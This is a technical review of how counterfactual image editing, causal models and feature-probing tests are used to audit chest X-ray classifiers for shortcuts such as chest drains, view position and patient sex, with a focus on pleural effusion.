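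The panel for the chest images consisted of a radiologist, two machine learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist with broad medical experience. They wrote separate notes before meeting. Their discussion of a classifier that predicted race shows why a plausible explanation still has to be checked. In the edited images, higher collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to look higher on AP films, and the panel expected more AP films among Black patients, who are admitted to hospital more often. Higher collarbones would then have made that prediction more likely. But in this dataset AP films made up 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images, which fits the StylEx result.

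Across eight classifiers for eye photographs and chest films, 42 attributes passed the automatic filter. The panel examined only 15 of them, including three of the eight attributes for abnormality. An expert in each field had chosen the 15 beforehand, partly by whether the change was easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. This saved time but probably favoured known signs over shortcuts, which are more likely to look faint or make no medical sense.

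### What do edits that flip a sex classifier alter?

If a sex classifier uses the known signs, an edit that changes its output from "female" to "male" should shrink the breast shadow, widen the rib cage, and perhaps alter the calcium in the rib cartilages. Neither audit tested this on chest films. Singla and colleagues edited images for effusion, cardiomegaly and edema (fluid in the lung tissue). The only relevant quantity they measured, heart width divided by chest width, hardly differs between the sexes.

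StylEx did examine a sex classifier, but one that used photographs of the retina. Making the blood vessels behind the retina more visible raised the predicted probability that the patient was male, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought the men and women in the dataset might differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation, but did not reach a conclusion. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that six attributes passed the filter for this classifier, but the panel examined only the visibility of these vessels.

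Adapting the recess test to sex would be fairly simple. An auditor could edit films to change the classifier's output from female to male and from male to female, then measure how much the area of the breast shadow, the width of the rib cage and the slope of the ribs change. If the output changes but none of these measurements does, the classifier is using something else, perhaps the abstract patterns that Carloni could not identify. Cartilage would be the hardest sign to test because the edited images in the MIMIC-CXR audit were only 256 pixels wide. If a film covers 35 cm, each pixel spans about 1.4 mm, and a thin line of calcium could easily be lost.

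This kind of edit changes whatever features the sex classifier uses, whereas an intervention on sex with a causal model is meant to show how the same patient would look as the other sex.

### When the generator removes the drain along with the disease

A generator learns the correlations in real radiographs. Most patients with a chest drain have, or recently had, air or fluid around the lung, so a generator used to edit the disease out of an image may remove the drain too. The edited image then suggests that the classifier uses drains, even if only the generator has linked them to the disease.

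In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues show this happening with pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. They trained a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, on 487,680 films from MIMIC-CXR, the NIH and Stanford. When they used LANCE, an editing method controlled only by a text prompt, to remove the pneumothorax, the chest drain also disappeared and the contrast fell.

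Their own method, RadEdit, uses two masks. An edit mask marks where the disease must go, and a keep mask marks what must stay, such as the drain. At each step the model estimates the noise with the text prompt (ε_text) and without it (ε₀), and combines the estimates:

ε = ε₀ + w · m_edit · (ε_text − ε₀)

The mask m_edit is 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere, so the prompt acts only on the disease. The weight *w* is 15, which is large enough to remove the disease completely. After each step, the program restores everything inside the keep mask from the original image. Areas outside both masks can still change slightly, which prevents a visible seam around the edit.

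The team used RadEdit to produce 628 films with a drain but no pneumothorax, whereas their real test set had only 16 such films. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the real test images was only 17.9% accurate on the edited ones. Every edited film was negative, so the classifier wrongly reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of them. Flaws in the editing could have caused this failure, so the team also tested a network that had learned to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that most of the edits were sound and that the first classifier relied heavily on drains.

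They obtained a similar result for COVID-19 with data like those of DeGrave and colleagues, in which the positive and negative films came from different sources. After RadEdit removed the disease but left the rest of the image, including the markers, unchanged, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 99.1% to 5.5%. A classifier trained on positive and negative films from the same source scored 74.4% on the original test set and 76.0% on the edited films.

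Effusion would be harder to edit. Pérez-García and colleagues assume that the disease and the confounder mostly occupy different parts of the image, and warn that edits may fail where structures overlap. A drain for an effusion often runs straight through the fluid. Under RadEdit's rules, the keep mask would take priority wherever the two masks overlap, leaving a strip of fluid around the drain. Someone also has to draw the masks. DiffEdit, which generates masks automatically, often included the drain in its pneumothorax mask, and its overlap with the experts' outlines was only 18.4 out of 100.

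### A detector that protects the confounder

In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied effusion itself and used a detector instead of masks. Using Stanford's CheXpert images, they added a black dot to the centre of most films with an effusion and a few healthy ones, in a ratio of 90 to 10. A classifier trained on these films learned to find the dot. It detected 97% of effusions when the dot was present and 2.2% when it was absent.

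Their program also uses a diffusion model. At each step it adjusts the image to flip the classifier's decision, stay close to the original, and ensure that a separate detector still finds the dot if it was there before. Without the detector, the program mostly flipped the decision by adding or removing the dot, and 26% of the edits left the dot's presence or absence unchanged. With the detector, 98% did, and the visible changes moved to the region where fluid collects. In a version with real support devices instead of dots, the figures were 76% without the detector and 99% with it.

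For an audit, the edits made without the detector are more accurate, because they revealed that the classifier depended on the dot. The edits made with the detector look much more reassuring. In these, the costophrenic angle fills or clears while the dot stays unchanged, and every edit flipped the classifier's decision. Yet on real films, this classifier missed nearly every effusion that had no dot. Either the program exaggerated the signs of fluid until even this classifier responded, or the small changes that Fathi and colleagues report throughout their edited images caused the flips. A plausible edit that flips the decision is therefore not enough to show that a classifier normally relies on the sign.

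An auditor who already knows about a confounder can still use the detector to see what else can change the output. The detector also produces better training images. The team added 200 edited films to the training set and retrained the classifier.

| Training images | Effusion with dot | Effusion without dot | Healthy with dot | Healthy without dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original films only | 97% | 2.2% | 8% | 100% |
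| With edits made without the detector | 98.5% | 0% | 16.6% | 100% |
| With edits made with the detector | 90.6% | 12.1% | 53.1% | 98.0% |

The figures are the share of films classified correctly. The edits made with the detector must contain some real evidence of effusion, because the second and third columns improved together. But the classifier still missed nearly nine in ten effusions on films without a dot. With real support devices, adding the edited films improved the corresponding figures by only about one percentage point.

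Real devices were a much weaker shortcut for the original classifier, which detected 92.7% of effusions in films with a device and 75.2% in films without one. Some of that gap may be because patients who need devices have larger effusions.

### Editing without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to explaining one opaque network with another, and their method uses no generator. It starts from an image classified as healthy and looks up the most similar image classified as diseased. For that diseased image, a tool called ReX has already found a minimal set of pixels that alone produces the diseased classification.

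The program takes the brightness values of those pixels and places a small rectangle on the healthy image. It shifts the pixels inside the rectangle towards those values, one step at a time, until the classifier's decision changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. The same image always gives the same result, and the user can choose where the rectangle goes.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With a strict limit on how far each image could change, the better of their two versions changed the classifier's decision on 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, more than a GAN or a diffusion model did. The GAN's edited images also resembled one another far more than the originals did, as if it had learned a single change and applied it to every image. On the skin images, the generative methods succeeded more often when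 larger changes were allowed, but often by replacing much of the picture.

The study included no chest films, but the program lets the user choose where to edit, which a recess-only edit requires. An auditor could place the rectangle on a healthy costophrenic angle and see whether the classifier changes its answer. However, the program copies brightness values without their arrangement, so it can whiten the corner but will not necessarily draw a meniscus. A changed answer would show that a whiter corner is enough for this classifier, and a breast shadow or a patch of pneumonia might have the same effect. The method also edits only from healthy to diseased, so it cannot show whether removing fluid would lower the output. It does not aim for realism, and the team has yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

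### Do edited images help radiologists judge a classifier?

Someone has to judge whether the changes in the edited images make sense. Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents to do so, but only for cardiomegaly, so their answers are not evidence about effusion. Each resident saw six films with the classifier's decision, first without an explanation and then with three explanations in random order: a heatmap, a CycleGAN edit and the team's own series of edited images.

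The residents rated their agreement that they understood the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.31 with the heatmap, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the edited series. Only the edited series differed significantly from no explanation. The analysis overstates the strength of this evidence because it treated the 72 answers as independent even though they came from 12 people.

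The written comments are more informative than the ratings. In 23 responses to the unexplained decisions, residents said they understood the decision because the classifier was right or because they assumed it reasoned as they did. One supposed that it was "just measuring the width of the heart compared to the thorax". So residents' confidence that they understand a classifier is evidently a poor test of whether they do. In 17 responses to the edited series, residents noticed changes in density or brightness unrelated to heart size. The team acknowledged that these might be shortcuts but did not investigate them.

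*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested whether edited images help radiologists recognise a wrong prediction. Two radiologists reviewed 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings, including effusion. Half were false alarms according to the dataset's labels. The radiologists saw each film once with three kinds of heatmap and once with an animation in which the evidence for the finding gradually disappeared, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

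Ideally, the animation would raise the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false alarms. Compared with the heatmaps, it raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false alarms rose by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57), so the animation did not make them better at noticing when the classifier was wrong. Only two radiologists took part, so the result may not hold for others.

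Individual films were sometimes more informative than the averages. In some false alarms for a mass, the animation shrank an implanted port, showing that the classifier had mistaken the port for a tumour. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax from the chest tube. This may be true, but a generator can remove a tube even if the classifier doesn't rely on it, so confirming the suspicion would require an edit that removes the tube and leaves the pneumothorax in place.

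## Does a pleural effusion classifier use the patient's sex?

Researchers can recover a patient's sex from the internal features of an ordinary effusion classifier, but there is much less evidence that such classifiers rely on sex to detect fluid. Testing whether a classifier uses information is harder than testing whether the classifier encodes it. The most direct tests give a classifier male and female versions of the same patient's radiograph, so they depend on how well a program can edit the image to change the patient's apparent sex.

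### Recovering sex from a frozen classifier

To test for encoding, researchers usually take a trained disease classifier, remove its final layer, freeze the rest, and train a new final layer to predict sex from the same internal features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, call this the supervised prediction layer information test, or SPLIT. Other researchers had used it on race and concluded from the high scores that disease classifiers were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues checked whether the test can support such a conclusion.

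They used 183,207 MIMIC-CXR images from 43,209 patients and 127,118 images from 42,884 patients in Stanford's CheXpert dataset. No patient was in both the training and test sets. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset to detect 14 findings. The AUC for effusion was 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.87 on CheXpert.

The team then ran SPLIT on this classifier and on three networks that could not have learned to use sex for diagnosis. One was trained on radiographs that all came from male patients, so sex could not help it predict the labels. Another was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The third was untrained, with random weights. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, where each range covers the separate scores for White, Asian and Black patients.

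| Source of the frozen features | AUC for recovering sex |
|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.92–0.94 |
| Disease classifier, men only | 0.89–0.94 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.89–0.92 |
| Network with random weights | 0.81–0.87 |
| *For comparison:* network trained to predict sex | 1.00 |

On CheXpert, the photograph network did slightly better, at 0.91 to 0.93. Training on disease labels therefore added very little to the score that features learned from photographs could reach. Most of the score comes from how visible sex is on a chest radiograph, so a SPLIT result means little without the photograph network's score for comparison.

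### Why a high score does not show use

Suppose a classifier has two internal features. Let F be 1 if there is fluid and 0 if not, and let S be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The features are h₁ = F + S and h₂ = F − S, and the effusion logit is

z = 4h₁ + 4h₂ − 4

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Effusion logit | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no fluid | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Woman, no fluid | 1 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
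| Man, fluid | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Woman, fluid | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both features respond to sex, and both have a large weight in the effusion logit. A new final layer that subtracts one feature from the other identifies every woman. But sex has no effect on the logit, because its contributions through the two features cancel.

Changing the weights from 4 and 4 to 5 and 3 makes the logit 8F + 2S − 4, so being a woman multiplies the predicted odds of an effusion by about 7.4. SPLIT still gives a perfect score, because it discards the only layer that differs between the two classifiers.

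The test is more informative when it fails to recover sex. If the features contain no trace of sex, the output can't depend on it, so Glocker and colleagues compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. But the test can also fail because the layers added to look for sex are too simple. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examines networks that learn from images paired with text. A single new layer could not recover race from some of them, but a small network with a hidden layer could. A classifier with only one final layer can make little use of information that takes a hidden layer to recover.

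### Do the classifier's errors and features differ by sex?

Glocker and colleagues also compared the classifier's errors in men and women, using one threshold for everyone that gave an overall false alarm rate of 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, the false alarm rate for effusion was 22% for men and 18% for women, with sensitivities of 84% and 83%. A classifier could produce such a gap by adding a little to every man's score, or while ignoring sex, if men without an effusion more often have other disease that looks like one.

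To tell these explanations apart, the team resampled the test set so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and in how common effusion was. On MIMIC-CXR, the false alarm rates moved closer together, to 21% for men and 19% for women. On CheXpert, they were 20% for both sexes before and after. The resampling did not match men with women directly, so the remaining gap on MIMIC-CXR could still reflect differences between the patients. The team also ran each classifier on the other hospital's images, and the differences between groups stayed much the same. This suggests that the differences came from the test patients, although both classifiers could have learned the same shortcut from their own hospital's data.

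The team next trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together from shared features. If sex helped to detect an effusion, supplying the sex labels might have improved detection, but the AUC on MIMIC-CXR stayed at 0.90. This is weak evidence that sex doesn't help, because a classifier that had already learned to recognize sex would not gain from the labels either. Glocker and colleagues reply that the joint network recovered sex almost perfectly, whereas SPLIT on the disease classifier scored about 0.07 lower. The disease classifier evidently encodes sex less strongly, but it could still make some use of that information.

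The joint network's sensitivity for each sex also differed from the original classifier's, although the AUC was unchanged. On MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity for effusion rose from 83% to 86% for women and fell from 84% to 82% for men. On CheXpert, it fell from 76% to 75% for women and rose from 77% to 78% for men. Adding a constant to every woman's logit can change sensitivity without changing the AUC within each sex, because the ranking among women stays the same. The MIMIC-CXR changes are larger than the usual variation between training runs, which was about half a percentage point. Training with sex labels may therefore have changed how the output differs between men and women, but not in a consistent direction.

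Finally, Glocker and colleagues examined the 1,024 internal features using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which images differ most. For the disease classifier on CheXpert, the main direction separated patients with an effusion from those with no finding. Men and women did not differ significantly along any of the first four directions, or in the effusion logit itself (p = 0.24). In the joint network, the main direction separated men from women and the second separated patients by disease. These two directions are at right angles, which suggests that the network encoded sex and disease largely separately, but its effusion logits still differed slightly between the sexes (p = 0.034).

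The p-value of 0.24 is weak evidence that sex has no effect. The team adjusted its p-values for multiple testing, which makes a real difference easier to miss. If they adjusted all 30 of the disease classifier's tests together, 0.24 corresponds to an unadjusted value of about 0.04. They also ran these tests only on CheXpert, and a small effect of sex could lie outside the first four components.

A simpler calculation avoids that last problem. Because the logit is a weighted sum of the features, the average difference between women's and men's logits is exactly

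Δz = Σₖ wₖ(h̄ₖ,women − h̄ₖ,men)

An auditor could calculate this for men and women with the same diagnosis, age and view position. A difference would still be ambiguous, since the men might have larger effusions than the women. In principle, comparing two versions of the same patient's radiograph avoids this problem.

### Changing sex with a causal model

A structural causal model describes how each variable arises from its causes. Every variable *x* has an equation

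x = f(causes of x, u)

where *u* stands for everything the model leaves out. For a radiograph, the causes might be the patient's age, sex, race and disease, and *u* covers the rest, such as build, posture and the position of the ribs. The intervention do(sex = male) replaces the equation for sex with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from selecting the male patients in a dataset, who may also be older or sicker than the women.

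De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) built such a model for MIMIC-CXR in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, and later audits draw on its design. In their causal graph, age, sex, race and pleural effusion all affect the image, and age also affects whether the patient has an effusion. The graph has no arrow from sex to effusion, so changing a patient's sex should leave the fluid unchanged. The program produces the edited image in three steps.

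1. **Infer what is particular to this patient.** A network works backwards from the image and the recorded attributes to *u*. The technical name for this step is abduction.
2. **Change sex.** The program sets sex to the other value and keeps *u*.
3. **Regenerate the image.** The generator draws the radiograph again from the new sex, the other attributes and the same *u*.

In this model, *u* consists of a code for the patient's overall appearance and a record of how far each pixel differs from the value the generator predicts. Suppose a woman's film has a brightness of 120 at some point over the lower lung, where the generator predicts 110 with a standard deviation of 5. The pixel is two standard deviations brighter than predicted. For a man with the same code, the generator predicts 95 with a standard deviation of 4, so the edited pixel gets the value 95 + 2 × 4 = 103. The edit darkens the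 lung by removing the breast shadow but keeps whatever made this patient's film unusually bright at that point.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked the edits with networks that predict each attribute from an image. When an edit changed the patient's sex, the AUC was 1.000 for the new sex and 0.969 for effusion, and the predicted age was off by an average of 6.5 years. Before the team fine-tuned the generator using these same predictors, the AUCs were 0.922 for sex and 0.931 for effusion. The later figures are less reassuring than they look, because a generator can learn to produce the intended predictions without drawing what a radiologist would recognise as the same fluid in a man's chest.

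The generated image also cannot be checked against a real one, because nobody has a radiograph of the same patient as the other sex. Any conclusion therefore depends on the assumed model being correct, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues stress. They assume that no unrecorded factor influences both an attribute and the image. Their graph does not include view position or chest drains. If bedside films were more common among men in the training data, the generator might learn to associate the look of a bedside film with being male and change it along with the sex. A classifier that used only view position would then appear to use sex.

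### Averaging over edited versions of a patient

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to effusion classifiers in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (September 2026). Their causal graph includes sex, age, race, lung size and effusion. For each patient, they generated 16 images, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, while keeping the disease fixed.

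Let g(x) be the classifier's probability for image *x*, and let x̃₁ to x̃_M be the M edited versions of one patient's film. The marginalised prediction is the average

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ g(x̃ₘ)

The variance measures how much the probability changes between versions:

V = (1/M) Σₘ (g(x̃ₘ) − p̄)²

The flip rate is the share of edited versions for which the classifier's decision differs from its decision on the original film. The team averages the variance and the flip rate over the test patients but keeps a separate marginalised prediction for each patient.

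In an example with only two edited versions, the classifier gives the original film of a woman with an effusion a probability of 0.65. It gives her regenerated female version 0.70 and the male version 0.40, so the marginalised prediction is 0.55 and the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. With a threshold of 0.5, only the male version changes the decision, so her flip rate is 50%.

Ibrahim and colleagues then calculate risk, the average of the usual training loss. The loss for a patient with an effusion is −ln p, so this patient contributes 0.43 to the ordinary risk and −ln 0.55 = 0.60 to the marginalised risk. They also report the average loss over the separate versions, which is 0.64 for this patient. This average can't be lower than the marginalised risk, and the gap tends to grow as the predictions for the versions differ more.

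Using every patient in both versions also makes the estimates more precise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients belong to some group and the classifier's scores have variance σ². The average score of the 100 real members then has a variance of σ²/100. If the generator adds noise with a variance of up to σ², the average over all 1,000 patients, edited to belong to the group, has a variance of at most about 2σ²/1,000, which is a fifth as large. This extra precision is useful only if the causal model is right, because a wrong model gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

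### A planted sex bias

To test whether these measures detect a classifier that uses sex, Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately biased the training data by randomly dropping most men with an effusion and most women without one. If each of the four groups had 100 patients, dropping 95% of these two groups would leave 5 men with an effusion and 100 without, and 100 women with an effusion and 5 without. Guessing that every woman has an effusion and no man does would then be right for 200 of the 210 remaining patients.

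They also made classifiers with a bias of known size by adding a constant to the logit for every woman, and others with a bias towards older patients. The test sets had equal numbers of men and women, with effusion equally common in both. The table gives results for classifiers that the team trained and tested on CheXpert.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Marginalised risk |
|---|---|---|
| No planted bias | 0.444 | 0.501 |
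| Sex bias, 80% dropped | 0.453 | 0.610 |
| Sex bias, 90% dropped | 0.452 | 0.614 |
| Sex bias, 95% dropped | 0.443 | 0.614 |
| 1 added to women's logits | 0.443 | 0.629 |
| 2 added to women's logits | 0.502 | 0.677 |
| Strongest age bias | 0.512 | 0.613 |

When training introduced the strongest sex bias, ordinary risk fell only from 0.444 to 0.443, while marginalised risk rose from 0.501 to 0.614. Someone who checked only ordinary risk would have passed the biased classifier. Across nine steps of increasing bias, ordinary risk rose in an average of 6.33 steps and marginalised risk in 8.33.

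Marginalised risk was much worse at measuring the size of the bias, since it hardly changed as the share of dropped patients went from 80% to 95%. It also did not show which attribute was involved. The classifiers with an age bias reached 0.612 or 0.613, almost the same as those with a sex bias, because each patient's 16 images vary sex and age together. An auditor has to change one attribute at a time to find out which one matters.

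The ordinary risk of the classifier with the strongest sex bias is also puzzling, because relying on sex should cause more mistakes on a balanced test set, where sex no longer predicts effusion. When the team trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, ordinary risk did rise, from 0.335 to 0.384. The CheXpert classifier may have learned to use sex only slightly, despite the skewed training data. If so, its marginalised risk must have risen partly for another reason. For example, a classifier trained on fewer images might be more sensitive to flaws in the generated images.

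The published figures also contain at least one error. For the classifier with 80% of patients dropped, the loss on the worst edited version averages 1.390, but the loss on the worst tenth of versions averages 1.991. This is impossible, because the loss on the worst version can't be lower than the average over the worst tenth. The error doesn't affect the risks in the table above, but it is a reason to rely on the overall pattern more than on any single number.

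### How many flips come from the generator?

In the cross-dataset test, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the classifiers and the image generator on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The classifier with no planted bias had a flip rate of 14.3%, roughly nine tenths of the 15.8% rate for the classifier with the strongest planted sex bias.

Some of the 14.3% may come from the "unbiased" classifier actually using the patient's sex, since it learned from ordinary hospital data, which has its own correlations. Some must come from changes in age, because making a 30-year-old look 90 changes much more than the patient's sex. The rest is generator error, including blurred or altered fluid and flaws absent from the real films the classifier was trained on. The study did not measure these shares separately, so the 14.3% can't be read as the rate at which changing only a patient's sex changes the diagnosis.

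The strongest bias from training raised the flip rate by 1.5 percentage points, about a third of the effect of adding 1 to every woman's logit. That offset raised the flip rate to 18.8%, and adding 2 raised it to 24.3%. Averaging over all 16 images dilutes any effect of sex, because half of them keep the patient's recorded sex. If the planted bias affected only the other half, the flip rate among those would have risen by about 3 points.

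As a control, the auditor would regenerate each film with the patient's own sex and age and count how often the classifier's decision flips. This edit should change nothing, so any flips would come from the generator. The auditor would then repeat the test, changing only the patient's sex. If 9% of decisions flipped in the control and 11% after the change of sex, sex would account for roughly 2 percentage points.

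Recording the direction of each change would also help, because neither the variance nor the flip rate captures it. Suppose changing two patients' radiographs from female to male raises one logit by 0.8 and lowers the other by 0.8. The average change is zero, which is what random generator error would tend to produce. If both logits fall by 0.8, the classifier is more likely to be using something that differs consistently between the male and female versions. That difference could still come from a consistent flaw in the generator, such as erasing some of the fluid along with the breast shadow. A radiologist, or a measurement such as the recess score, would have to confirm that the fluid is unchanged. Even then, a sound classifier might respond to fluid that has become easier to see.

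Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend using them alongside checks of the generator and ordinary external testing. The stability measures, including the flip rate, correlated strongly with differences in AUC between patient groups. This may be their most practical result, because a hospital could calculate the stability measures without the disease labels that AUC requires, and use them to decide which classifiers to examine more closely.

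### Does stronger encoding go with larger performance gaps?

Other studies compare many classifiers to test whether those that encode sex, race or age more strongly also perform less equally across groups. In the largest, which Trafton reported on, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*). To measure how strongly a model encoded an attribute, they froze the network and trained a new output layer to predict that attribute, as in SPLIT. They defined the performance gap for each disease as the difference between groups in the share of cases the classifier missed.

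The correlation between encoding and the gap was 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex, where encoding accounts for about 35% of the variation in the gap. The main text gives no figure for effusion and sex. Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers take demographic shortcuts, but the correlation could also arise because some training settings make a network encode more of everything and also change its errors in each group.

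The performance gap between men and women can also change when the same classifier is tested at another hospital. One of the team's classifiers for "No Finding", trained at Stanford, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A gap at one hospital therefore does not by itself show that the classifier uses sex. Other differences between male and female patients, including breast tissue over the lungs and how often they have drains, can also produce a gap.

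Comparisons of individual models agree with the correlations but have the same weakness. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a network that Google had pretrained on more than 800,000 radiographs for others to build on. Men and women differed significantly along all four main directions of its features, but along none of those of the ordinary CheXpert classifier. Classifiers built on the Google network also had larger performance gaps. Their combined score for sensitivity and false alarms was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for women on "No Finding". For effusion, the team highlights a drop of 10.7% to 11.6% among Black patients. The two networks also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of encoding sex.

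*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a similar combination in a model trained on images and text. The model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could detect, and its performance gaps were larger than theirs. It missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

Changing how strongly a model encodes demographic attributes gives stronger evidence than comparing existing models. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) made these attributes harder to detect and reduced performance gaps. Yang and colleagues found that training a network to hide demographic attributes gave the smallest gaps, on average, on outside datasets. Choosing the models that encoded these attributes least also gave better results there than choosing those with the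 smallest gaps in Boston. But these training methods alter much of what a network learns, so the weaker encoding may not have caused the improvement.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, made a narrower change. They used LEACE, a formula that removes whatever a single linear layer could use to recover an attribute, to erase sex, race and age together from frozen networks' features of CheXpert images. They then trained new diagnostic layers on what was left. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often the classifier called sick patients healthy. The result suggests that diagnostic layers use some demographic information, or something closely correlated with it. But it concerns age and "No Finding", so it does not settle whether an effusion classifier uses sex.

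An auditor could use the same formula to test an existing effusion classifier. They would erase only sex from its internal features, keep its final layer unchanged, and measure how far each patient's logit moved. If the logits hardly changed, the final layer would be making little use of the sex information that a linear layer can recover. A large change would be harder to interpret, because erasing sex also removes part of any sign of fluid that is correlated with sex in the data. Balancing the men and women for effusion and its severity before erasing sex would reduce that problem.

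## Which confounders can stand in for pleural effusion?

A confounder can stand in for pleural effusion if it leaves a trace on the film and is more common among patients labelled as having fluid. The main candidates are view position, breast tissue, chest drains and other equipment, and the lasting effects of earlier illness. Experiments show that chest radiograph classifiers can learn several of these shortcuts. It is less clear how far ordinary effusion classifiers rely on them, because most experiments either created the correlation artificially or studied another disease.

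In an early demonstration, Jabbour and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a patient attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one version, every patient with the disease was a woman and every patient without it was a man. They tested this classifier on patients whose sex was unrelated to the disease, and compared it with a classifier trained on a similar number of images without the skew. For pneumonia, the skew lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, on MIMIC-CXR, and from 0.82 to 0.63 on Stanford's CheXpert images. For heart failure among the team's own patients in Michigan, it lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66.

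Skewing the data by age, body mass index, race, marital status or type of insurance also lowered the AUC. Insurance isn't visible on a radiograph, but a network predicted with an AUC of 0.70 whether patients had Medicaid. Age alone predicted this equally well, so the network may have been estimating age. An invisible confounder can therefore matter if it correlates with something visible.

Pacemakers were the only treatment in the experiment and the only attribute that did not lower the AUC. A network detected them easily (AUC 0.97), but only 9% of the Michigan patients had one, too few for the result to show that the heart failure classifier did not use them.

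A perfect correlation is an extreme test, because a network that detects only the attribute can fit every training label. Hospital data have weaker correlations, so an auditor also needs to know how a network's reliance on the attribute grows as the correlation gets stronger.

### View position

Patients with a large effusion are often too ill to stand, so they are more likely to have an AP film taken at the bedside than a standing PA film. The two views are also easy to tell apart. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that separated them in NIH images with an AUC of 1.000 to three decimal places.

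They then trained effusion classifiers at ten levels of planted correlation between effusion and the PA view. At the weakest level, about half of the patients with an effusion had a PA film. At the strongest, about 95% did, and 81% of the PA films showed an effusion, but only 0.6% of the AP films did. To test the classifiers, they used their image generator, RadCF, to redraw each test film in the other view. RadCF follows the same procedure as the causal models that change a patient's sex.

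The share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% at the weakest level of planted correlation to 47% at the strongest. As a control, the team flipped the original films, shifted them slightly or altered their colours, and the share of predictions that changed stayed flat across the levels. This control does not involve the generator, so it can't rule out errors in the redrawn films. But the team used the same generator for all ten levels, so its errors alone would not easily explain why the share rose with the planted correlation.

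The 11% is not quite a baseline for a classifier trained without bias. Even at the weakest level of bias, 17.9% of the PA training films and 9.9% of the AP ones showed an effusion, because the films without an effusion were mostly AP. A sound classifier might also change some answers, since fluid looks different when the patient lies down.

Xing and colleagues present the result as a shortcut that ordinary accuracy measures miss, because the AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. But the AUC fell towards the bottom of that range as the bias increased. Anyone comparing the ten levels would have noticed the fall, although they could not have identified view position as the cause from the AUC alone. The team describe their test sets as biased too, but the fall suggests that the test films probably had a weaker correlation than the training films. If the test films had the strongest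 planted correlation, calling every PA film positive would give an AUC of about 0.96.

The planted correlation is also the reverse of the one in ordinary practice, where effusion is associated with the AP view. Xing and colleagues acknowledge the usual direction elsewhere, with an arrow from effusion to view in their causal graph. The audit is good evidence that a classifier will learn to use view position when it predicts the label in the training data, but it does not measure how much a classifier trained on ordinary hospital films does so. Better evidence on that comes from Janizek and colleagues, who improved a pneumonia classifier's results at outside hospitals by training it to ignore view position.

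RadCF's errors limit how the audit's percentages can be interpreted. The 47% change rate is not the share of patients whose diagnosis depends on view alone, because RadCF may also change the effusion status when it edits the view. According to separate networks used to check the edited films, RadCF produced the intended view 99.6% of the time but preserved the patient's effusion status in only 72.6% of cases. Some of these apparent changes in effusion status must be the networks' errors, since their AUC for effusion was 0.86 on PA films and 0.81 on AP films. The results also depend on which classifier is used for checking. When RadCF was used to add or remove an effusion, its measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47% across six publicly available classifiers.

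The team also tried to remove the shortcut by adding training films that RadCF had redrawn in the other view. They compared this with duplicating films that had rare combinations of view and effusion, and with adding copies of films altered in ordinary ways. The table gives the share of predictions that changed with the view.

| Training films | Weakest correlation | Middle level | Strongest correlation |
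|---|---|---|---|
| Biased films only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Cropped, rotated or recoloured copies added | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
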